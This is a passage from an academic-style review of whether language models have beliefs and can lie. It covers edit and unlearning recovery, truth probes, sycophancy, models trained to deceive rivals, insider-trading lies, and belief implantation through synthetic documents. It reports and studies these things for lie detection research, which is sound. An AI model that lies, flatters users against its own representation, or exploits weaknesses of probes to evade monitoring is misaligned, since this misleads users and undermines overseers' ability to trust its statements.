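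A fact can remain in a language model after an edit has changed the model's answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used ROME and MEMIT to edit three models of up to 7 billion weights, for instance to say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They then trained a single mask, a fixed pattern of weights to switch off, to undo many such edits. On edits not used in training, the mask made the original answer more likely than the new one in 68–82% of cases, while switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. Because the mask was trained on other facts, it could not have supplied the original answers, so that information must still have been in the model. They trace the effect to attention, explaining that the edit sends such a strong signal to later layers that those layers make too little use of what the rest of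 the network supplies.

An edited model that outputs "krypton" may therefore resemble Henry when he searches the bedroom for his keys. The answer contradicts information that the model still stores but that has little influence on its output. A lie detector that compared statements with everything in the weights would wrongly classify the answer as a lie.

Attempts to delete facts from a model, known as unlearning, often leave some of them recoverable. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that existing attacks could recover a substantial share of supposedly deleted facts. With five of the unlearning methods it tested, questions that needed two or more steps usually recovered more than direct questions did. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests for deleted facts by training the model further on paragraphs about the deleted topic that leave out the answers to the test questions. It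 treats any recovery as a sign that the information was still there, but the paragraphs might have helped the model work the answers out again.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes that objection less plausible. Harmless sentences with a similar structure to the deleted ones brought back more of the deleted material than sentences on the same topic. In one setting, a few updates on similarly structured sentences restored the deleted words, while long training on same-topic text restored nothing. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that training on unrelated material mostly moved the weights back in the direction they had come from, though results from the networks it studied may not apply well to chatbots. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) recovered hidden information in a small network partly by resetting a single bias, but it cautions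 that unlearning in language models may not work the same way.

None of this proves that facts in a language model are inseparable. Henry can lose his memory of the car keys and keep his other memories, even though no surgeon could remove only that one. The failures also suggest a different problem from the one Ramsey and colleagues described. In Network A, no part stood for a particular proposition, whereas in these models the trouble seems to be partly that a fact can reach the output by several routes, so blocking one leaves the others. A fact with several copies could still be separate from other facts, but an engineer would have to find every copy to remove it.

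Training a model on many documents that state a fact adds it more thoroughly than changing a few weights does. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a procedure in which one model writes invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that all support the new fact, and another model trains on them. Without precautions, such as starting each document with a special label, the trained model tended to mention the fact when answering unrelated questions. A person who has just learned something may do this too, but a belief that comes up regardless of the topic is not separately active in the way common sense requires.

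### Following an answer through its steps

Knowing whether a fact can be removed from a model would not show whether the model used it in a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, produced particular answers. They built a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs, and many are recognisable as a concept, such as Texas. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then tested the result by changing activations in the original model.

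When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised that answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The tracing showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while those for naming a capital stayed about the same. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

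The tracing also found a shortcut that led to "Austin" without going through Texas. Both routes were active, much as Clouseau reasons from both the train and the hotel in one version of his case. Suppose the Texas route adds 3 points to Austin's score, the shortcut adds 2, and no other city has more than 1. Switching off either route alone leaves "Austin" in the lead, so by Clark's test, neither would count as a cause. Replacing Texas with California moves 3 points to Sacramento, which then beats Austin's remaining 2. A swap can therefore reveal a route that deletion would miss, and a record of the original run shows that the route was active before anyone interfered.

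Deletion is also unreliable because a network can make up for the loss, a possibility Stich had raised about Clouseau. In a 2023 study that Holmov and colleagues cite, Thomas McGrath and others found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, later layers increased their contributions and partly restored the output.

Two routes produced the answer to this question, so it can make sense to ask which stored information caused a particular answer, even in a network with distributed representations. It is less clear that these causes were beliefs. "Texas" is a concept, and the nearest thing to a belief that Dallas is in Texas is the connection through which the Dallas features activate the Texas features. That connection might instead reflect a looser association between the city and the state. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model uses the same connection to answer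 other questions that depend on where Dallas is.

We also do not know how often such tracing would succeed. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Their second network does not account for part of each computation or for how the model directs its attention. If a chatbot wrongly agreed that Australia's capital is Sydney, an investigator using this method would probably not find out why.

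Another of their examples bears on intention. The model was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It activated features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, and changing these features changed how that line ended. Azaria and Mitchell had described how a model can end up stating a falsehood by choosing one token at a time, but this model sometimes represents a possible ending before it starts a line. The case for calling a sentence a lie would be stronger if a model represented a false conclusion, and its falsity, before writing the sentence.

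### Which premise in the prompt produced the answer

Premises in the prompt are easier to test, because an experimenter can change one sentence and leave the others alone. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short stories. In one, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. A capable model says that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When they changed the story so that Carol saw Ben instead, the answer changed in about 99% of cases in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. When the story stated what Carol believed, adding a sentence about what she saw made almost no difference.

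They also gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, stories with conflicting premises. When a story stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described the character watching someone paint it another colour, the model answered with the new colour 91% of the time. When the character did not see the object being painted, the model answered with the stated belief 84% of the time. Because each premise leads to a different answer, the answer shows which one prevailed. Clouseau's two beliefs, in contrast, support the same conclusion. If Carol had both heard that the cup was blue and seen Anna paint it blue, changing either sentence alone might not change the answer, so an experimenter would have to look inside the model.

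### How a model keeps stated facts apart

Given the prompt "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a model must keep track of who has which job. A memory that only added up statements in the 1990 code could not do this. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2, does it. The activations for each word have one component for its meaning and another that works as a tag. "Greg" and "nurse" have matching tags, and "Laura" and "physicist" have a different matching pair.

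The researchers' propositional probes read names and attributes from the model's activations and pair those whose tags match best, producing statements such as "Greg works as a nurse". The tags occupy about 50 of the activations' 5,120 dimensions. When the researchers swapped two people's tags, the model's answers about them also swapped, so the probes are reading tags that the model uses, not just a by-product.

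The probes recovered all six facts about two people in 97% of simple texts, but in only 55% of short stories and 26% of stories in Spanish. In most of the failures, they still got some of the facts right. The probes also recovered many of the true facts when the model answered wrongly. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the simple texts, the model's answers gave all the facts correctly in only 7% of cases, while the probes did in 98%. In another test, they trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. On a measure of overlap with the true facts, its answers scored 0 and the probes scored 0.68.

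This is better evidence of lying than a truth direction is, because it shows which fact the model has represented and not only whether it marks a statement as true. However, a model that follows an instruction to answer the opposite is not trying to mislead the person who gave the instruction. The probes also cover only a small set of names, countries, jobs and foods, and their tags did not clearly separate the second and third people in a text about three. Most importantly, the probes read facts that the model has just seen in the prompt. Each sentence in a prompt has its own tokens, which attention can use or ignore, whereas facts stored in the model share weights. Success with prompt facts about Greg and Laura is therefore little reason to expect success with a stored fact such as the capital of Australia.

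A model must also distinguish what someone believes from what is true. If a story says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, the model should answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. Steele and colleagues found that models do this in two steps. A small part of the activations, which they call a value slot, holds a colour. Another part, the router, acts at the end of the question and selects whether the answer gives Anna's colour or the real one. They identified the slot by copying it from one story into another and seeing the answer change. A slot found with questions about belief had 87–95% of its usual effect on questions about reality, across three families of models.

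By contrast, copying the router from a story about another object in another colour switched the answer between Anna's colour and the real one in every case, and the other story's colour never appeared. Removing the router for belief from OLMo-2-7B cut the model's accuracy on questions about Anna from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

A probe trained on the colour words in one of the models classified with perfect accuracy whether each word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. Yet changing the value slot at those words did not affect which of the two the model reported. Information that a probe can read may therefore play no part in the step under study. Someone who examined only the slot would find "blue" and "red" without learning which one the model treats as real.

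The router suggests one way to describe sycophancy, though it is not evidence that the model believes anything, because Anna's belief is not the model's own. A chatbot that agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital might represent "Sydney" as the user's belief and "Canberra" as the fact, then give the user's answer when asked for the fact. The stories about cups can't establish this, because their prompts supply both answers. Testing it would require looking for the same arrangement when one answer comes from the user and the other from the weights.

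Beliefs can also be more complex than a name joined to an attribute. Someone may believe that either Greg or Laura is a nurse without knowing which, and the lists that propositional probes produce could not express that. Steele and colleagues found that, in one model, beliefs about other beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, used the same value slot as simple beliefs but a separate router. If this holds more widely, a model can build some complex contents from parts it already uses for simple ones. "Or" and "if" may be harder because they join whole statements, and a model could accept "Greg or Laura is a nurse" without accepting either statement on its own.

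## Whether a model's truth representation counts as belief and shapes what it says

A probe can separate true statements from false ones by reading something that the model neither believes nor uses. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for treating a representation in a language model as belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. It should do for the model roughly what beliefs do for a person, and help researchers understand and predict the model.

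### The four criteria

Accuracy requires a probe that reads the representation to be mostly right about questions whose answers the model should know. If beliefs help explain why a model does well, many of them must be true. Similarly, when we try to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, though she may be wrong about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since developers could fill a model's training data with falsehoods, but reasonableness is harder to test. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so they can't use "humans have free will", though they might want to know what a model thinks about it.

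Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. The same probe should also work on compound statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

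Uniformity requires one way of reading the representation to work across subjects, so researchers can test for it by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement "pragmatic". If every subject needed its own probe, researchers could not find out what a model believes about subjects where they don't know the answers. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

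The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter shifts the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. This criterion is hard to test in general because a belief's effects depend on the rest of the system. For example, a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things.

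None of the four criteria requires a separate part for each belief. Network A, the small network from 1990, would do well on three of them. It classified its training statements correctly, used one direction for dogs, cats and fish, and computed its answers from that direction. It would fail the coherence criterion because its 16-digit codes had no way to express "not" or "and". Ramsey and colleagues instead denied that it had beliefs because nothing in it stood for one proposition alone.

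Leaving out that requirement is an advantage if the question is whether a chatbot stated something it took to be false. One mechanism could mark every statement as true or false, and we would need only its mark for this statement at the time. But the omission leaves a gap when the question is about reasons, because a model could meet all four criteria without there being any fact about whether the closed hotel or the cancelled train led it to conclude that the butler was lying. An experimenter could test for this by changing the mark on the hotel statement and then the one on the train statement, just as the umbrella experiment changes the mark on a single statement. However, the criterion requires only that the model tend to use its truth representation, so a model could satisfy it without passing this more specific test.

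### Information without belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a system can carry information without believing it. We can learn the capital of France from a dictionary, or what animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They add that even a state that represents the world may not be a belief, because a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but someone who believes it is mistaken, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen.

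They argue that, by this standard, a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs. Training shapes its internal states to give good probabilities for the next token, so a state is defective if it makes those predictions worse, whether or not it is false. This applies even to a model with a detailed picture of the world, since a simpler and less accurate picture might predict the text better. But developers usually train chatbots further on people's ratings. If the ratings reward truthful replies, truth can become the standard for the internal states that help produce those replies, which would make them beliefs.

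The condition excludes some representations that might meet all four criteria. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that truth directions form because they help a model predict text. On this view, that usefulness would not make them beliefs. They found that a truth direction can form in a simplified one-layer network even when every training sequence is true, so training could not have favoured that direction for telling true sequences from false ones.

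However, the argument may exclude too much. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, so by the same reasoning a human brain state would be defective only if it made reproduction less likely. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that truth becomes a standard for people's brain states in other ways, for example when other people correct their mistakes.

Their condition also makes belief depend on a model's history. Two chatbots with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, if one got its weights by chance and the other from training for truthfulness. Training also rarely rewards truth alone. Suppose raters reward both correct answers and agreement, and a chatbot says "Sydney" because of a state that training shaped to predict what the user wants to hear. That state is not a belief that Sydney is the capital, because being false would not make it defective. To show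 that the chatbot had lied by the traditional definition, we would have to find a second state that training had shaped for truth and that represented "Sydney" as false.

### One study that applies all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria by training linear probes on the models' overall activations and on single attention heads. Large models did very well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

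The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. This fits Pandey's finding that switching off certain heads made a small Google model agree with more of its users' errors. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, so steering matters more to them than how the network stores the information.

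Moderate coherence is harder to interpret. People's beliefs aren't fully coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. But if a probe gives different readings for two wordings of the same claim, a lie detector based on that probe could label a chatbot's claim a lie in one wording and honest in the other.

The uniformity result does not show whether the model uses a single representation of truth across subjects. A probe that works on every subject might have found such a representation, or training the probe on varied data might have combined several separate ones into one direction.

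### Five kinds of truth and one kind of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that some directions in a model mark truth in general, others mark it for only one kind of statement, and others fall in between. They tested this mainly on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth.

| Kind of truth | Example | False or opposite version |
|---|---|---|
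| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | It is wrong |

A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Most of the probes also transferred to at least some earlier tests in which models lied to reach a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

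The probes were poor at detecting sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, first with no added context and then with a short biography of an expert user, such as a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley, and the answer that user favoured. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model gave up its original answer for the user's. They paired each such reply with one in which the same user favoured the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both replies but contradicted its earlier answer in only one. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUC of about 0.55 on these pairs, little better than guessing.

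This could mean that the probes missed the model's recognition that its reply was false, or that the expert had persuaded the model. If it was persuaded, a perfect belief detector would mark both replies as sincere, and its AUC would be 0.5. The model gave way in only 8.5% of cases overall, and less often when it was more confident, which is how a reasonable listener would treat an expert's opinion. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases in which the model had given its first answer a probability above one half, or only those in which that answer was correct. Neither filter rules out persuasion, since someone who is 60% sure of a correct answer may still be persuaded by a professor.

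The probes also failed a second test. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then labelled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations near 1, but the scores were again about 0.55. On most accounts of lying, a true statement that the speaker believes is not a lie, so this test measures instruction-following more than honesty.

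### One direction or several combined

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of data together, including sycophancy, and it did well on all of them. So one direction works for every kind they tested, though training probes on one kind of truth hadn't produced it. This doesn't show that the model itself has a general mark of truth. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for true facts, −1 for false ones, and 0 for replies to experts. The second is 1 when the model sticks to its earlier answer, −1 when it gives that answer up, and 0 for plain facts. A probe that adds the two would do well on both kinds of data, even though neither activation works for both.

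| Input | Activations | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False fact | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Honest reply | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophantic reply | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained on facts learns the direction (1, 0) and doesn't distinguish the two replies. A probe trained on everything learns (1, 1) and classifies all four inputs correctly, although the model has two separate signals and may never add them. In this example, the second signal tracks whether the model has departed from its earlier answer, not whether the reply is true, and it would be present whether the model was flattering the expert or had come to agree. So the recovery after joint training can't show whether the sycophantic replies were lies.

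Ying and colleagues tried to separate directions that track truth across several kinds of data from directions that track it in only one. They trained a probe on all the data, removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this several times. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked on one kind of data and were close to chance on the rest. This is evidence that the model represents truth partly in separate ways for different kinds of data, even though probes trained on one kind transfer well to others.

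The angle between two probes can be a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them, and probes can differ in the other dimensions without classifying anything differently. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each dimension by how much the test data varied along it:

similarity(A, B) = (A · ΣB) / √[(A · ΣA)(B · ΣB)]

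Here A and B are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations, which records how they vary together. Suppose A is (1, 3) and B is (1, −3). Their ordinary similarity is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. If the activations have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between them, the weighted similarity is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83.

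The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary one explained 56%. The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is almost perfect on that data, another whose scores closely match will also do well. Still, the result means that truth directions at right angles to one another are weak evidence against uniformity.

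### What further training changes

Ying and colleagues compared chatbots with the base models they were built from, which had learned only to predict text. The comparison left out ethical statements. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chatbot versions. Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

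They suggest that this may help explain why chatbots are more sycophantic than base models. Training might have separated the signal for sycophancy from the signals for other falsehoods, so a chatbot could contradict its earlier answer without activating whatever usually marks a falsehood. Or training might have made the chatbot agreeable first, and that might have changed the directions. If training instead made chatbots more willing to learn from experts, their sycophantic replies would be sincere, and we would also expect truth probes to be worse at distinguishing those replies from honest ones.

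### Pushing along truth directions

To test for use, Ying and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the model's activations in one layer and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

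Steering with specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more, so the general direction may have done harm because it mixed sycophancy with factual truth. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and very small when it favoured the wrong one. Steering mainly changed the model's confidence and did not reliably change its answers.

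The general direction therefore came closest to uniformity but did worse on use than most of the specific directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. If so, a general direction might be good for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour.

### Removing truth directions from a model in character

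Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, removed truth directions from models to test whether their answers depend on them. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labelled as true 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3–6% without it. The truth probes' readings for these statements also moved towards "true". It looked as if the persona had changed what the models took to be true, and that this had changed their answers.

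But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. If a persona had raised the share of period falsehoods a model accepted from 5% to 65%, the largest reduction would still leave it accepting about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but the direction it found accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

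*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much less change in the readings. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and scored statements that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in character raised the score of these statements by only 0.05, to 0.43. Training a model on bad medical advice, which made it broadly malicious, raised its scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28.

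The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a model prompted to play a historical figure treated falsehoods the figure would have believed differently from other falsehoods, but not differently enough to group them with truths. They used different personas and scales from Ghosh. They also found that probe readings weakly predicted behaviour. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those that scored one above. This correlation doesn't show that the models used what the probes measured.

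### A probe that cannot tell truth from the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show another way to misread a probe. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its scores were almost perfectly backwards.

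The probe's training data can explain this result without the model having hidden the truth or stopped representing it. With allies, the true number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could not learn to tell them apart. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000, so the information was still there. However, this probe may have been reading a copy of the number in the prompt rather than a judgement by the model.

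Ghosh's probes might have the same ambiguity. The true answer and the expected answer are usually the same when a model is not playing a character, but they differ when it answers as a scholar from 1500. When the model took that role, the probes' readings moved towards the scholar's answers. The probes may therefore be detecting the answer the model is expected to give, rather than a change in what it believes.

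Jayabahu also found that the direction that best predicted the truth had little influence on the answers. Pushing the trained Gemma model along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a model that had only been instructed to deceive rivals, pushing along this direction varied the share of truthful answers from 37% to 52% on trials where the secret number was 1. Pushing along the direction learned only from allies varied that share from 16% to 93%.

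### Why the tests of use disagree

The table compares the experiments that tested use, including the one by Marks and Tegmark, who changed how LLaMA-2 labelled Spanish statements.

| Experiment | What the model was doing | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Labelling statements true or false | Added or subtracted a truth direction | Labels changed strongly |
| Mendozza and Søgaard | Various tasks | Steered along the probes' directions | Behaviour changed reliably |
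| Ying and colleagues | Answering factual questions | Added specific or general directions | Small gains from specific ones, a small loss from the general one |
| Ghosh | Judging statements in character | Removed truth directions | The persona's effect fell by 0–13% |
| Jayabahu | Lying to rivals | Pushed along the best truth direction | Almost no answers became truthful |

Adding a signal tests whether it can change a model's answer, while removing it tests whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a model calls a statement true if 0.1t + 0.9c is positive, where t is its truth signal and c is a signal for what its character would say. If a persona sets both to 1, the total is 1. Removing the truth signal leaves 0.9, so the answer stays the same, and an experimenter would conclude that the signal accounts for a tenth of the effect. But pushing the truth signal to −10 gives a total of −0.1,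 which flips the answer, so the model would pass a steering test despite failing a removal test. In Jayabahu's game, a Qwen model reached 57% truthful answers on trials where the number was 1 only after a push more than twice the usual size of its activations.

The task explains the result for the Spanish statements better than the size of the pushes does, because Marks and Tegmark scaled their pushes to the ordinary difference between true and false statements. To label a statement true or false, a model needs information about whether it is true, but to answer in character it needs information about what the character would say. A model may therefore use a truth representation for some tasks and not for others.

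Removal tests can also underestimate how much a model uses a representation, because the model may compensate for what was removed. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares several interventions on a direction that encodes which of two events causes the other. Erasing the direction disrupted the model's internal comparison of paired questions. Changing the direction's strength did not flip the model's yes-or-no answers, but replacing the model's whole hidden state with one from a matching question did. An experimenter who only changed the direction's strength would have missed that the model uses it.

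### When the signal does not produce the statement

A truth signal may be relevant to whether a false statement was a lie even if it played no part in producing the statement. When people lie, something other than their opinion often determines what they say. A shop assistant may tell a customer that an ugly coat suits him only because she wants to sell it. Her opinion of the coat doesn't produce the compliment, but it is still her opinion, because she wouldn't buy the coat herself and would tell a friend that it was ugly.

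An accusation of lying therefore requires that the model use its truth signal for something, though not necessarily for the disputed statement. We could test this by asking a chatbot to book a flight to the Australian parliament after it has agreed that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it books Canberra, but books Sydney when we remove the truth signal, then the signal guides its actions even though it says the opposite. This would be much better evidence of a lie than a probe reading alone. If removing the signal never changed anything the chatbot did, the signal might carry information about what is true without being a belief.

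Ghosh and Jayabahu measured the effect on the disputed answers themselves. A weak effect on those answers could mean that the model is lying, that it is playing a character, or that it never uses its truth representation.

Even when the signal agrees with the statement, it may not have helped produce it. In Ghosh's experiment, the readings moved towards "true" for falsehoods that the models then asserted, so a lie detector based on those readings would be more likely to classify them as sincere. But the persona may have caused the readings and the answers separately. If the signal is a belief, the answer could still count as honest under a definition that only compares a statement with a belief. To claim that the model gave the answer because it believed it, we would need evidence that the signal helped produce the answer, and Ghosh found little.

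## Judging what a model believes from its behaviour

Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour. On this view, an observer can attribute beliefs to a system without evidence about truth signals or stored facts, and a system with distributed storage can still lie. But its behaviour has to be consistent enough to interpret in this way, and has to allow for a difference between what the system says and what it believes.

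### Interpreting a chatbot

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains how this kind of interpretation works. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. An interpreter has to work out both together. If a chatbot books a flight to Sydney for a user who wants to visit the Australian parliament, we can say that it wants to help and believes the parliament is in Sydney. We could also say that it knows the parliament is in Canberra and wants the user to miss it. Only its behaviour in other situations can favour one explanation over the other.

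Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that a chatbot does too little to be interpreted in this way because it only writes text. They argue that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs, and that coding agents, which write, test and repair programs over many steps, already do much more. But users set these agents' goals, the agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, and their training may have given them a mix of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires.

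Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better these models get at mimicking human language, the more inclined people are to overestimate how human-like they are. Words such as "knows" and "believes" add to the problem. This is awkward for interpretationists, whose evidence that a chatbot has beliefs is largely that it talks like something that has them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the way people ordinarily talk about chatbots gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to them, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way. Other evidence could outweigh that reason, and the paper recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

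Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability. As Shanahan and others have noted, a slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see its outputs as serving a single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess today need not share goals with the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different people different things because it does not always say what it believes. Its inconsistency would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

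The replies have different implications for a chatbot that tells one user the capital of Australia is Canberra and agrees with another that it is Sydney. If each conversation is a separate agent, both agents may have been sincere, but if a single agent wants to please people, it probably lied to the second user.

People who doubt that chatbots have minds can still use such interpretations. Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. The Simons Foundation's announcement of one of his talks, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents". A developer could define honesty as making statements that match one's quasi-beliefs, and then compare two models without settling the dispute that began in 1990.

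However, Chalmers lets the interpreter use more than behaviour. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could work out a stranger's beliefs from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. For AI systems, Chalmers would include the weights, the activations and the system's history. He proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes over time, such as the goal of winning a chess game and a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win it. The log would have to record the kind of attitude as well as its content, because a system that represents "the capital is Sydney" might be judging it, supposing it or aiming to say it. An extended log would also record which attitudes led to which others, which we need to know when an accusation of lying concerns a model's reasons.

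### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model cannot replace watching what it does in different circumstances. Their main worry is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a climber who believes a rope would probably hold may still treat it as unsafe and choose another. Acceptance influences behaviour, occurs across topics and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet many of the criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief.

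Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. The climber, for example, would use the first rope to tie up a parcel. Friedman and Duede would therefore vary the evidence and the stakes to find out whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. They think a probe trained only to separate true statements from false ones is too coarse to tell the two apart.

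A sycophantic chatbot may accept, for the purposes of a conversation, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Suppose the user then mentions that a wrong answer would cost them a lot of money, and the chatbot switches to "Canberra". It has learned nothing new about Australia, so it had probably accepted "Sydney" without believing it. Raising the stakes is an imperfect test, because it might also lead a chatbot to reconsider what it believes. Friedman and Duede also mention the theory that people's beliefs are fragmented and differ from one context to another. If the same is true of chatbots, a change of answer might be a change of belief.

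Friedman and Duede compare their position with a criticism of neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. The comparison supports using behaviour to decide what to look for inside a model, and it leaves a role for probes. An experimenter could change the stakes and record a probe's readings each time. They also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer.

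### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* counts lies by comparing a model's answers in different circumstances. It defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020. The test has four steps:

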